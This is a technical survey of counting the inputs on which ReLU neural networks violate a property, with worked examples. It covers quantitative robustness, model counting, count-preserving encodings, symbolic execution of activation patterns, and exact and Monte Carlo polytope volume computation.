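# Counting the inputs on which a neural network fails: volume computation, model counting and the problem of floating-point arithmetic

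## What counting adds to neural network verification

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, which prove statements about programs rather than testing them on examples. A trained network is a fixed function from one list of numbers to another. Verification usually ends either with a proof that this function meets a requirement on every input in some set, or with a single input on which it does not. Quantitative verification also measures the number or share of inputs in the set that violate the requirement. In its symbolic form, analysts write the network and the requirement as mathematical constraints and then measure or count the solutions.

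The networks in this literature are mostly feedforward classifiers with ReLU activations. Such a network takes input features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by weights learned in training, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output.

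### The yes/no question

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs called the input region, and a property that the output should have throughout that region. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example, a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The region is the square in which both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output is never negative. For the input (1, 0), the hidden neurons compute the sums 5 and −1, the ReLU turns these into 5 and 0, and the output is −5. The property therefore fails, because a single violating input is enough.

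The most widely studied property is local robustness, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). A network is locally robust around a correctly classified example if it assigns the same class to every input within a small distance ε of that example. A verifier searches this region for an input that violates the property, and either proves that none exists or stops when it finds one and returns it as a counterexample.

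Verifiers have become good at deciding whether a network fails on any input in a region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning verifier in the field's annual competition settled 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Counting adds nothing to a proof, which already shows that no input in the region fails. But in the other 37% of cases the verifier returns a single failing input, and the full set of failures could be a tiny part of the region or nearly all of it.

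Whether the number of failing inputs matters depends on the application. Downing and Bultan (2023) argue in *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis* that in many domains no network can be perfect. Heavy enough rain will stop any system from reading lane markings, as it stops human drivers, so declaring every candidate network "not robust to rain" doesn't help anyone choose between them. They also claim that a network with more violating inputs is more vulnerable to deliberate attack, but this claim seems weaker. An attacker who tries inputs blindly is more likely to succeed when there are many violating inputs, but one who can search cleverly needs only one and may find it just as fast when there are few. The case for counting is strongest where failures come from noise or ordinary variation.

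Ordinary verification can also produce a number, with less computation than counting, by enlarging the region step by step until the first violating input appears and reporting the distance. Downing and Bultan point out that this distance does not measure the density of violations. Two networks can have their nearest violating input at the same distance even if one fails at only a few isolated points beyond it and the other fails almost everywhere.

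### Quantitative robustness

The usual measure is quantitative robustness, written R. Downing, Eiers and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, start from an input region S that contains an example with a known correct class, and define

R = (size of the set of inputs in S that get the same class as the example) / (size of S).

If the network classifies the example correctly, R = 1 means that the region contains no violating input, and R = 0.9 means that the network misclassifies a tenth of it. Marzari and colleagues instead use the fraction of inputs in the region that violate the property, which they call the violation rate. For robustness properties, it equals 1 − R.

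Downing and colleagues motivate the measure with two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. Network A has one hidden layer of 60 neurons and an accuracy of 84.21%. Network B has two hidden layers of 15 neurons each and an accuracy of 89.47%. To define the region, they take the data of one patient with the disease, fix 20 of the measurements and let the other two take any allowed value. Both networks compute with numbers spaced 1/16 apart, and the measurements run from −1 to 1, so each free measurement has 33 possible values and the region contains 33 × 33 = 1,089 inputs.

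Each network misclassifies some of these inputs, so an ordinary verifier returns the same result for both. The tool VerQ2 follows the possible paths through a network and counts the inputs that take each one. It finds 12 violating inputs for A and 273 for B, so R is about 0.989 for A and 0.749 for B.

The more accurate network does much worse on this patient. Over 11 regions, however, B does better, with an average R of 0.954 against 0.904 for A. B's lowest R is also higher, at 0.749 against 0.427 for A. B scored the same 0.749 in the example, so the example is probably its worst region. If the example is one of the 11, B averages about 0.97 on the other ten and A about 0.90.

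The numbers can inform the choice between the two networks but not settle it, because, as Downing and colleagues say, the choice depends on how important the individual case is. Eleven regions are also very few for ranking two networks, and a plain average gives every region the same weight. Still, the numbers provide a basis for comparing the networks, which the yes/no test on the example region could not.

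Marzari and colleagues suggest that developers could also reduce such a number during training, or use it to estimate how often the network will act unsafely. The second use requires care because it depends on how "size" is defined.

### Three meanings of size

For the Parkinson's networks, the size of a set is the number of inputs in it. Other work uses volume or probability, and the three measures can give very different results for the same network.

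Suppose a network takes a single input x, at least 0 and below 1, and errs exactly when x is less than 0.25. By volume, which in one dimension is length, it errs on 25% of the region. If x is a standard 32-bit floating-point number, the format most software uses for fractions, the network errs on about 98% of the representable inputs, because these numbers are more densely spaced near zero. If in practice x follows a bell curve centred on 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of an error is below one in a million.

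All of these figures are correct. The volume describes the network as a function on the real numbers and does not depend on which computer runs the network. The number of representable inputs describes what can physically reach the program, so it is the right quantity for a claim such as "exactly 12 inputs fail". This number depends on the number format. The unit square in the miniature example above contains 101 × 101 = 10,201 points if inputs have two decimal places, and 1,002,001 if they have three. Marzari and colleagues assume such a discrete input space in their analysis and suggest using the finest resolution the machine can represent.

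When the concern is how often a network will fail, the relevant quantity is a probability, which requires someone to supply an input distribution. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) tests whether the output meets its specification with probability at least η under a given distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability when the inputs carry Gaussian noise. Such noise has no maximum, so a yes/no question over a bounded region does not quite fit this case. The method divides the input space into boxes and proves some of them entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the true probability of safety, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper limit.

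The other two measures also depend on a distribution, but an implicit one. The share of volume equals the probability of a violating input if inputs are uniformly distributed over the region, and the share of representable inputs equals that probability if every representable input is equally likely. The second assumption is strange for floating-point inputs, because floating-point numbers are concentrated near zero and few natural quantities are distributed that way. So R is a failure rate only to the extent that real inputs follow the corresponding distribution.

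### Measuring and counting solutions

Symbolic methods describe the violating inputs by a formula and then find the size of its solution set. Shaw, Sarkar and Meel (2025) explain in *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* that the second step is model counting when the variables take discrete values and volume computation when the constraints are linear over real numbers.

Their example is a formula with two real variables, x and y, that holds if both lie strictly between 20 and 40 or both lie strictly between 10 and 30. Each condition describes a square of area 400. The squares overlap in a square of area 100, so the solution set has area 400 + 400 − 100 = 700. Volume computation for networks works the same way with many more dimensions and pieces, and it must also avoid counting overlaps twice.

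If x and y are restricted to whole numbers, the same formula becomes a model counting problem. In logic, a model is an assignment of values to the variables that makes the formula true. Each square contains 19 × 19 = 361 whole-number points and the overlap contains 9 × 9 = 81, so there are 2 × 361 − 81 = 641 models, compared with a volume of 700. On a grid with steps of 0.1 there are 69,401 models, and multiplying by the area of a grid cell, 0.01, gives 694.01. On an even grid, this product approaches the volume as the steps shrink, but floating-point numbers are not evenly spaced.

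Model counting is harder than deciding whether a solution exists, because it must account for every solution rather than find just one. Some counters therefore estimate the count. *Model Counting in the Wild* (2024) defines an approximate counter as one whose answer lies within a factor 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user picks ε and δ. This guarantee is probabilistic, whereas a sound bound is an upper or lower limit that holds with certainty.

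Formulas for networks contain variables for hidden neurons and intermediate results as well as for the inputs, but the count should cover only the inputs. Projected model counting can do this because it treats two solutions as one if they agree on a chosen set of variables. *Exploiting Treewidth for Projected Model Counting and its Limits* (2018) gives a small example with four true-or-false variables, a, b, p1 and p2. The formula forces a to be true, requires at least one of b and p1 to be true, and leaves p2 free. That allows three combinations of b and p1, each with two values of p2, so there are six models. Projected onto p1 and p2, the count is four, because each of their four combinations extends to at least one full solution. Two of them extend to two solutions each, so the full count of six would be too high if p1 and p2 were a network's inputs.

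According to *Projected Model Counting* (2015), a plain count is safe when the variables of interest fully determine all the others. A network's input determines the value of each hidden neuron, so a careful encoding can sometimes do without projection. Projection is still needed if the encoding has helper variables that can take several values for the same input.

### The central difficulty

A fixed-point network computes with evenly spaced numbers. The Parkinson's networks use eight binary digits, four of them after the point, so 2.75 is written as 0010.1100. Dropping the point turns this into the whole number 44, and arithmetic on such values becomes integer arithmetic with some rounding rules. The extreme case is a binarised network, whose weights and activations take only two values.

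Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. They cover a very wide range, but the gaps between them are uneven. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers differ by about 0.0000001 just above 1 and by about 0.00006 just above 1,000. The computer also rounds after each operation, so the network as it runs differs slightly from its mathematical definition. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, an activation function that mathematically never decreases as its input grows, sometimes does decrease in 32-bit arithmetic.

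Ordinary verifiers have the same problem, and Ladner and colleagues note that many of them implicitly assume real arithmetic. When a verifier reports a violation, though, the competition's organisers partly address the problem by running the submitted counterexample through a fixed reference program and checking the output. They concede that the verdict on an input very close to the boundary may still depend on the details of the software. A volume cannot be checked this way, and it does not show whether rounding has slightly moved the boundary of the violating region.

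Downing and Bultan described the resulting dilemma in 2023. Volume computation gives accurate results for real numbers, but the real-valued domain is not equivalent to the floating-point one. Model counting can be exact, but they call it "incredibly difficult for floating point constraints", and the complex constraints that networks generate make it harder. They still see value in symbolic methods because a completed symbolic analysis can establish that a region contains no violating input, whereas a tool that samples inputs can miss the few that exist and find none.

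VerQ2's exact answers for the two Parkinson's networks, 12 and 273, do not contradict them. Those networks use fixed-point numbers, which convert to integers, and tools for counting integers already existed.

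## Encoding a network as constraints that can be counted

Model counters and volume tools work on formulas, so the network must first be translated into formulas. One way is to follow the network's computation case by case, which produces many small systems of linear inequalities. The other is to describe the whole computation in a single large formula.

### Counting the paths of a program

The case-by-case approach comes from software testing. Symbolic execution runs a program on variables instead of specific inputs. At a branch such as "if a = b", it explores both outcomes and records the condition for each. The conjunction of the conditions along one route through the program, called the path condition, describes exactly the inputs that take that route.

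Testers usually want to know only whether a path condition has a solution. *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution* (Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser, 2012) also counts the solutions. If all inputs are equally likely, the number of solutions divided by the number of possible inputs is the probability that the program takes the path.

Their main example is a program that reads three whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 as side lengths and decides what kind of triangle they form. There are 2,001³ possible inputs, about eight billion, and 1,000 of them are equilateral triangles. The probability that a random input is an equilateral triangle is therefore 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, and the tool computes exactly this number. Random testing would need about eight million attempts on average to find one.

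Such counts can also expose mistakes. Geldenhuys and colleagues compared four programs for this task on sides from 0 to 2³⁰. The two correct programs classify about 50% of inputs as scalene, meaning valid triangles with three different sides, but the program from the main example classifies only 16.7% that way. A reversed comparison in the printed program probably explains the difference. The program rejects a triangle if a + c ≥ b, where it should test a + c ≤ b, so it accepts only inputs with b greater than a + c, which make up one sixth of the total, or 16.7%. The researchers instead point to integer overflow, in which a sum too large for the number format wraps around to a negative value. That can't be the main cause, because the sum of two sides in this range reaches the overflow limit of 2³¹ only if both are at their maximum.

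They counted solutions with LattE, which accepts only a conjunction of linear inequalities. Path conditions mostly have this form, but a test such as x ≠ 0 allows two separate ranges, so a path with n such tests can require up to 2ⁿ calls to LattE. ReLU networks don't need such tests, so in this respect they suit the method better than ordinary programs do.

Fully connected networks are poorly suited to slicing, one of the main optimisations in the 2012 work. Slicing ignores conditions that share no variables with the current test, directly or through other conditions. In a fully connected network, nearly every condition involves every input, so slicing can remove few of them.

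Converse, Filieri and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to neural networks in *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*. *NeuroSPF*, a tool by Usman, Noller and colleagues (2021), translates a trained network into Java so that Symbolic PathFinder, which Geldenhuys and colleagues had extended, can analyse it.

### Branching at each ReLU

A network does not normally contain "if" statements, but Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, observed that a ReLU can be written as one that returns its input if the input is greater than 0 and returns 0 otherwise. A path through the resulting program then corresponds to an activation pattern, a record of which neurons are on and which are off.

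The following network is small enough to analyse by hand and will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

An input violates the property if y exceeds 1/2.

Symbolic execution begins with the whole unit square. The first neuron is on if x1 + x2 > 1, which is true for only some inputs in the square, so the analysis splits the square in two. The second neuron is on if x1 > x2, which is true for only some inputs in each half, so each half splits again, giving four paths.

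On the path where both neurons are on, each ReLU returns its sum unchanged, so y = (x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 − 1. The input (0.9, 0.3) takes this path. Its hidden neurons have the values 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 0.8, and 2(0.9) − 1 is also 0.8. On the other paths, 0 replaces the sum of any neuron that is off.

| h1, h2 | Path condition inside the unit square | y on this path | Violation if |
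|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | 2x1 − 1 | x1 > 3/4 |
| on, off | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 > 3/2 |
| off, on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 > 1/2 |
| off, off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0 | never |

The last column shows the property as one more branch. On the path where both neurons are off, the test y > 1/2 becomes 0 > 1/2, so a constraint solver drops this branch as infeasible. The violating inputs therefore form three pieces, each described by a path condition and one more inequality.

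The same step handles deeper networks. A neuron in a second hidden layer would behave like the test y > 1/2, which is a different linear inequality on each path. The neuron's sum is linear in x1 and x2 as long as the pattern of the earlier neurons does not change.

Under real semantics, each path condition describes a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a polygon in two dimensions or a polyhedron in three. Each linear inequality cuts the input region along a flat boundary and keeps one side. In the example, the cuts run along the two diagonals of the square and leave four triangles. Each input has only one activation pattern, so the pieces don't overlap and their sizes can be added up.

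### Inputs on the boundary

If x1 = x2, the second neuron's sum is exactly 0, and the ReLU returns 0 whether the neuron counts as on or off. Gopinath and colleagues classify this case as off, while the worked example in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) classifies it as on. Either convention is fine if the analysis applies it consistently.

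If both branches include the boundary, a count that adds up the pieces would include each boundary point at least twice. This does not affect a volume, because a line has no area, but on a grid with two decimal places, 101 points of the unit square lie on the boundary x1 = x2.

The two hidden neurons in the 2023 example have opposite sums, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. The sums can't both be negative, so no input turns both neurons off. Both neurons are on only if x1 = x2, when both sums are 0. A solver will keep the pattern with both on because it has solutions, although its polytope is only a line and adds nothing to the volume.

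### Dropping infeasible branches

A network with n hidden neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable activation patterns, but in practice most of them are impossible within a given input region. In the running example, all four patterns occur in the full square. If the region is restricted to inputs with x1 ≥ 3/4 and x2 ≤ 1/4, then x1 − x2 is at least 1/2, so the second neuron is always on and only two patterns remain.

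The effect is much stronger in larger networks. The Parkinson's network A from the previous section has 60 hidden neurons in one layer, which gives 2⁶⁰ conceivable patterns, more than a billion billion. But only two of its measurements could vary. With exact arithmetic, each neuron would divide the plane of these two measurements along a straight line, and 60 lines can cut a plane into at most 1,831 pieces. This limit rises steeply if more inputs vary or the network has more layers.

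To benefit from this, the analysis has to check each branch as it appears and abandon the infeasible ones before exploring what lies beyond them. Downing and colleagues report that these checks take up most of the time in VerQ2's symbolic execution. They use two shortcuts:

- VerQ2 keeps track of the signs of intermediate values. If all terms of a neuron's sum are positive, for instance, the neuron must be on and there is no need to call the solver.
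- VerQ2 also remembers one concrete input that follows the current path. This input must take one of the next branches, so that branch is feasible, and only the others need checking.

Together, the shortcuts made the analysis 1.43 times as fast on the Parkinson's networks and 1.13 times as fast on the breast cancer networks, excluding cases that timed out with or without them. When the solver can't determine whether a branch is feasible, VerQ2 keeps the branch. This takes extra time but doesn't affect an exact result, because an impossible branch adds 0 to the final count.

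A complete count requires every feasible path, but some uses of symbolic execution need fewer. DeepCheck, the tool by Gopinath and colleagues, starts from a specific image and follows only that image's path. It then makes one or two pixels variable and searches for values that change the predicted class without changing the activation pattern. For an image of the digit 3, it found that setting one particular pixel to black changes the prediction to 8. This is useful for finding attacks, but the search misses violating inputs with any other activation pattern, so it can't count all of them in the region.

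### Writing the network as one formula

The alternative is to avoid separate paths and state all the cases at once. For the running example, the formula requires x1 and x2 to lie between 0 and 1, and adds

s1 = x1 + x2 − 1, and either (s1 > 0 and h1 = s1) or (s1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0)

s2 = x1 − x2, and either (s2 > 0 and h2 = s2) or (s2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0)

y = h1 + h2, and y > 1/2

Each further neuron adds one such line, so the formula grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, while the number of paths can double with every neuron. But a counter still has to account for all the combinations of "either" and "or", though it may be able to do so more efficiently than by going through them one at a time.

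If the inputs have finitely many values, the formula can be written with only true-or-false variables. Bit-blasting represents each number by its binary digits and each addition or multiplication by a circuit like the ones in a processor. *QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021) obtains such a formula by translating the network into a C program and passing it to an existing program checker. Binarised networks have a more direct encoding, with one logical constraint per neuron. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) uses this encoding in its tool, NPAQ. Downing and colleagues chose not to encode numbers as bits in VerQ2 because they wanted to use programs that count the whole-number solutions of linear constraints.

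Boolean counters generally take formulas in conjunctive normal form, or CNF. A CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause is a list of variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true. Directly rewriting a formula in CNF can make it exponentially longer. Encoders avoid this by adding helper variables for intermediate results, but these variables can make the count wrong.

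### How helper variables spoil a count

An encoding is good enough for an ordinary verifier if the new formula has a solution exactly when the original has one. Baluta and colleagues point out that this is not enough for counting, because the new formula may have many more solutions than the original.

Take two input bits, a and b, and the requirement that at least one of them is true. Three of the four possible inputs satisfy it. Now suppose an encoder adds a helper variable h, which is meant to be true when a and b are both true, but writes down only half of this definition: if h is true, then a is true and b is true. The formula now has these solutions:

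| a | b | h |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | false |
| false | true | false |
| true | true | false |
| true | true | true |

The encoding is still satisfiable, so a verifier would give the right answer. But a plain count returns 4, the total number of possible inputs, which would wrongly suggest that the requirement always holds. Dividing the count by 2 wouldn't correct it, because only one of the three inputs is counted twice. The error can be much larger in a large formula. If 20 helper variables are free for one input, that input alone contributes 2²⁰ solutions, more than a million.

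ReLUs can cause a similar problem. A common encoding in ordinary verifiers gives each neuron a true-or-false variable that marks it as on or off, and permits both values if the sum is exactly 0. This doesn't affect a verifier's answer, but a counter would count the inputs on the boundary more than once.

### Encodings that preserve the count

One remedy is to complete the definition of each helper variable. In the example, the missing half is "if a and b are true, then h is true". Adding it removes the third row of the table, so each input extends to exactly one full solution and a plain count gives 3. The constraints for the running example already have this property, since x1 and x2 determine s1, s2, h1, h2 and y.

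VerQ2 achieves the same thing for rounding. Multiplying two fixed-point numbers produces extra digits, so the tool has to round the result, and it represents the rounded value by a new whole-number variable n. If e is the value before rounding and the format has four binary digits after the point, the constraint is

16n − 8 ≤ e < 16n + 8.

For e = 24, only n = 2 fits. If the right-hand inequality also allowed equality, n = 1 would fit too, so the formula would have two solutions for the same input and the count would be wrong.

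Aziz, Chu and colleagues (2015), in *#∃SAT*, say that most standard encodings define their helper variables completely, but that the most efficient encoding sometimes does not. The other remedy is projected model counting, which counts solutions with the same input values as one. In the table above, projecting onto a and b gives a count of 3 even with the incomplete definition. Projected counting is needed often enough that *The Model Counting Competition 2020* (2020) had a separate track for it.

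Aziz and colleagues describe one method of projected counting that adapts an ordinary counter to try values for the variables of interest first. Once these are all set in some part of the formula, the counter looks for a single solution for the remaining variables in that part, then moves on. Another method starts from any solution and looks for a smaller set of input values that still guarantees one. In their example with three variables of interest, p, q and r, the first solution has p and r true and q false. Making p and r true guarantees a solution whatever the value of q, so the counter can record two inputs at once. It then adds a clause that excludes both and continues until no solutions remain, ending with a count of four.

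NPAQ relies on projection and comes with a proof that its encoding is suitable for it. In their preprint, Baluta and colleagues call the necessary relation equi-witnessability, and the published version renames it equicardinality. It has two conditions:

- Every solution of the original formula extends to at least one solution of the encoding.
- Every solution of the encoding, once the helper variables are removed, is a solution of the original.

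The first condition preserves every solution and the second rules out false ones, so the projected count of the encoding equals the plain count of the original. Projection is still necessary because the definition allows an input to have several extensions.

NPAQ's encoding can have several solutions for the same input. Each input fixes the variables for the neurons, but it can leave free some variables in the sorting circuits, which NPAQ uses to count how many bits are true. Baluta and colleagues give the example of requiring two input bits to both be true. This requirement has one solution, but its encoding has two because one output of the sorting circuit can take either value. Projecting onto the input bits brings the count back to one.

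Because a network's formula combines thousands of small constraints, proving the two conditions for the whole formula at once would be impractical. Baluta and colleagues show that proving them for each constraint separately is enough, as long as no two encodings share a helper variable. Otherwise, one constraint might require a shared variable to be true while another requires it to be false for the same input. The combined formula would then have no solution for that input, and the count would be too low.

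## Computing the volume of the violating region

Symbolic execution produces one polytope of violating inputs for each activation pattern under which the property can fail. Under real semantics, the polytopes don't overlap, so the volume of the violating region is the sum of their volumes. Dividing this sum by the volume of the input region gives 1 − R.

In the running example, the polytopes are polygons:

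| h1, h2 | Violating inputs | Area |
|---|---|---|
| on, on | quadrilateral with corners (3/4, 1/4), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (3/4, 3/4) | 3/16 |
| on, off | triangle with corners (1/2, 1), (1, 1) and (3/4, 3/4) | 1/16 |
| off, on | triangle with corners (1/2, 0), (1, 0) and (3/4, 1/4) | 1/16 |
| off, off | none | 0 |

The areas add up to 5/16. The unit square has an area of 1, so R = 11/16, or about 0.69.

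For a larger network, the computation time depends on the number of polytopes and the time each one takes. Each polytope has as many dimensions as there are inputs that can vary, regardless of the number of neurons. Network A from the Parkinson's example, with two free measurements, would give at most 1,831 polygons, and a computer can calculate the area of a polygon almost instantly. If all 784 pixels of a small image can vary, each polytope has 784 dimensions.

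### Exact volume of one polytope

The easiest shape to measure is a simplex, which is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three. A simplex in d dimensions has d + 1 corners, v0 to vd, and

volume = |det(v1 − v0, ..., vd − v0)| / d!

One way to compute a polytope's volume is therefore to cut it into simplices and add up their volumes. In the example, a line from (3/4, 1/4) to (1, 1) cuts the quadrilateral into triangles with areas 1/8 and 1/16, which add up to 3/16.

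Another way is to add some simplices and subtract others. *Volume of Hypercubes Clipped by Hyperplanes and Combinatorial Identities* (2015) credits one such method to Lawrence. In two dimensions, it extends the two edges at each corner until they hit a fixed line, and measures the triangle between the corner and the line. With the horizontal axis as the line, the quadrilateral's corners contribute as follows:

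- (1, 1) gives a triangle with area 1/2, which contains the whole quadrilateral and some space to the left of it and below it.
- (3/4, 3/4) gives a triangle with area 9/32, which is the excess on the left.
- (3/4, 1/4) gives a triangle with area 1/32, which is the excess below.
- (1, 0) lies on the axis and gives 0.

The area is 1/2 − 9/32 − 1/32 = 3/16, as before. The directions of the edges determine which terms to subtract, so a program can do this in any dimension without a picture.

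The subtractions in Lawrence's method are unreliable in floating-point arithmetic, because a small rounding error in a large term can exceed the true volume. *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* (2021), which uses volumes to find the probabilities of voting outcomes, gives an extreme example. For one polytope, the program VINCI returned a volume of about 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ with Lawrence's method and about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵ with a different method. The first result is too large by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁷. *Software for Exact Integration of Polynomials over Polyhedra* (2011) reports that VINCI's implementation of Lawrence's method also produced negative volumes.

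Computing with exact fractions avoids rounding errors but is slower. It is possible for networks because every weight stored as a floating-point number is also a fraction. Papers in this literature often call a method "exact" when only its formula is exact, and a program that evaluates the formula with rounding can still give a wrong result.

### Why the cost climbs with dimension

A path condition is a list of inequalities, but many volume methods also require the corners of the region those inequalities define, and there can be far more corners than inequalities. A cube in d dimensions is defined by 2d inequalities and has 2ᵈ corners, so with 40 dimensions there are 80 inequalities and about a trillion corners.

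Methods that don't list the corners have a similar difficulty. Lasserre's method, for example, divides a polytope into pyramids whose bases are its flat sides, or facets. In d dimensions, the volume of a pyramid is its height times the volume of its base, divided by d. Each base is itself a polytope with one dimension less, so the method has to divide it into pyramids too, and so on.

A 14-dimensional cube has 14 facets that don't touch a chosen corner. Each of these has 13 such facets of its own, and so on, so a naive recursion produces 14!, or about 87 billion, simplices. Many branches reach the same faces, and the cube has only about 4.8 million of them. Programs can therefore save a great deal of time by storing the result for each face, but this takes memory, and the number of faces still grows exponentially with the dimension.

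Büeler, Enge and Fukuda (2000), in *Exact Volume Computation for Polytopes*, compared the known algorithms using VINCI. Twenty years later, Enge (2020), in *[Re] Volume computation for polytopes*, repeated the experiments on a laptop. Most computations ran between about 50 and 200 times as fast as in 1997, but most of the problems that had been intractable still were. HOT, one of the better methods, took 0.05 seconds for a cube in 9 dimensions, 0.22 seconds in 10 and 35 seconds in 14.

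No method was best for every polytope. Lasserre's method took 0.09 seconds on the 14-dimensional cube but 16 seconds on a nine-dimensional polytope with 512 facets and 18 corners, for which HOT took about a thousandth of a second. In *Algebraic Volume for Polytope Arise from Ehrhart Theory*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2023) call this the field's traditional problem and propose a method that they say performs well on both kinds of polytope.

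In Enge's tests, the polytopes made from random inequalities are probably the closest match to a network's path conditions. In ten dimensions, Lasserre's method took 0.3 seconds with 20 inequalities and 5.7 seconds with 25. At 5.7 seconds each, computing the volumes of 1,000 violating polytopes for a network with ten free inputs would take over an hour and a half, which is feasible. But a path condition can contain an inequality for every neuron whose sign isn't fixed, so real networks could take much longer.

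Researchers disagree about where exact computation stops being practical. Emiris and Fisikopoulos put the limit for several programs, including Normaliz, at 15 dimensions for general polytopes. *Polytope volume by descent in the face lattice* (2018), which describes the method in Normaliz, partly disputes that limit. Even a limit of 20 or 30 dimensions would exclude regions in which every pixel of an image varies, and known hardness results for exact volume make a general solution unlikely.

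### Estimating a volume with random walks

The volume of a polytope can be estimated by drawing random points from a box around it and measuring the fraction that fall inside, but this can fail in high dimensions. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, while a 20-dimensional ball fills only about one part in 40 million of the cube around it, so most samples of a million points would miss the ball completely.

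Dyer, Frieze and Kannan found a way around this, now called multi-phase Monte Carlo. It replaces the single tiny ratio with a chain of moderate ones. Ge, Ma and Zhang (2014), in *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes*, implemented it in a tool called PolyVest, which works as follows for a polytope in n dimensions:

1. Stretch and shift the polytope so that it contains a ball of radius 1 and fits into a ball of radius 2n, and record how much this changes the volume. This step matters because a random walk explores a long, thin shape very slowly.
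2. Place a series of balls between these two, each with twice the volume of the one before. The part of the polytope inside each ball is one body in a nested sequence. The first body is the small ball, whose volume is known, and the last is the whole polytope.
3. For each pair of neighbouring bodies, draw random points from the larger one and count how many fall into the smaller one. If 60% do, the larger body has about 1/0.6 = 1.67 times the volume of the smaller one.
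4. Multiply the volume of the small ball by all of these ratios, and undo the change in volume from the first step.

Each ratio lies between 1 and 2, so a large share of the points falls into the smaller body. Because the polytope is convex and contains the centre of the balls, its share of a ball cannot increase as the ball grows, so the ratio cannot exceed 2.

A square with corners at (±1, ±1) needs only one stage. The circle of radius 1 has an area of 3.1416. If 785 out of 1,000 random points in the square fall inside the circle, the estimated ratio of the square's area to the circle's is 1,000/785 = 1.274. This gives an estimated area of 4.002 for the square, compared with a true area of 4. In 20 dimensions, PolyVest would use 107 stages, and the errors in the 107 ratios would compound. It therefore uses 171,200 points per stage.

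The remaining problem is to draw random points from a body that may have trillions of corners. PolyVest does this with a random walk called hit-and-run. At each step, it picks a direction, finds the two points where the line through the current point in that direction leaves the body, and jumps to a random point between them. Finding these two points requires only the inequalities and the radius of the ball. After enough steps, the position is almost uniformly distributed over the body, wherever the walk started.

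Ge and colleagues sped up the walk by changing only one coordinate at a time. They also started with the largest body and worked inwards, so they could reuse points that fell into a smaller body. This avoids generating more than half of the points.

For a cube in ten dimensions with a volume of 1,024, PolyVest returned 1,015 in 0.4 seconds. For a cube in 40 dimensions, it took 73 seconds and its estimate was 7% too low. Over 100 runs on the 40-dimensional cube, the central 95% of results spanned about ±9%. Emiris and Fisikopoulos report estimating volumes in a few hundred dimensions with a related method.

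In theory, these algorithms have the same kind of probabilistic guarantee as approximate counters, with an error ε and a failure probability δ chosen by the user. According to *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025), the fastest known algorithm for well-rounded bodies takes a number of steps that grows roughly as d³/ε². This growth is modest, but the constant factors are so large that, according to Ge and colleagues, the theoretical algorithms are almost infeasible even in low dimensions. PolyVest therefore uses fewer samples than the theory requires. The evidence for its accuracy comes instead from experiments with shapes whose volumes are known and from consistency checks, such as cutting a polytope in two and testing whether the estimated volumes of the halves add up to that of the whole.

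Computing the volume of a network's violating region takes many such estimates, one for each polytope. If each estimate is within 10% of the true volume, so is their sum, because no volume is negative. But the chance that at least one estimate fails grows with the number of estimates. To be 95% sure that all of 1,000 estimates are within 10%, a user could allow each one a failure probability of 0.005%.

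Estimating the volume of the violating region directly is also much better than estimating the volume of the rest and subtracting it from the total. If 0.1% of the inputs violate the property, a 10% error in the violating volume changes the result to 0.09% or 0.11%. The same relative error in the volume of the other 99.9% would be about 10 percentage points, which would make the result useless.

### Volumes of logical formulas

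The methods so far measure one polytope at a time. A tool can also start from the single formula for the whole network, which joins linear inequalities with "and" and "or". Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether such a formula has a solution, and a few tools compute the volume of its solution set.

Completely defining the helper variables makes a plain count of solutions correct, but it makes a plain volume meaningless. The formula for the running example has seven real variables: x1, x2, s1, s2, h1, h2 and y. The inputs x1 and x2 determine the other five, so the solutions form a two-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional space, and this surface has a volume of 0. The tool must either replace the helper variables with expressions in x1 and x2, as symbolic execution does, or project the solutions onto the inputs.

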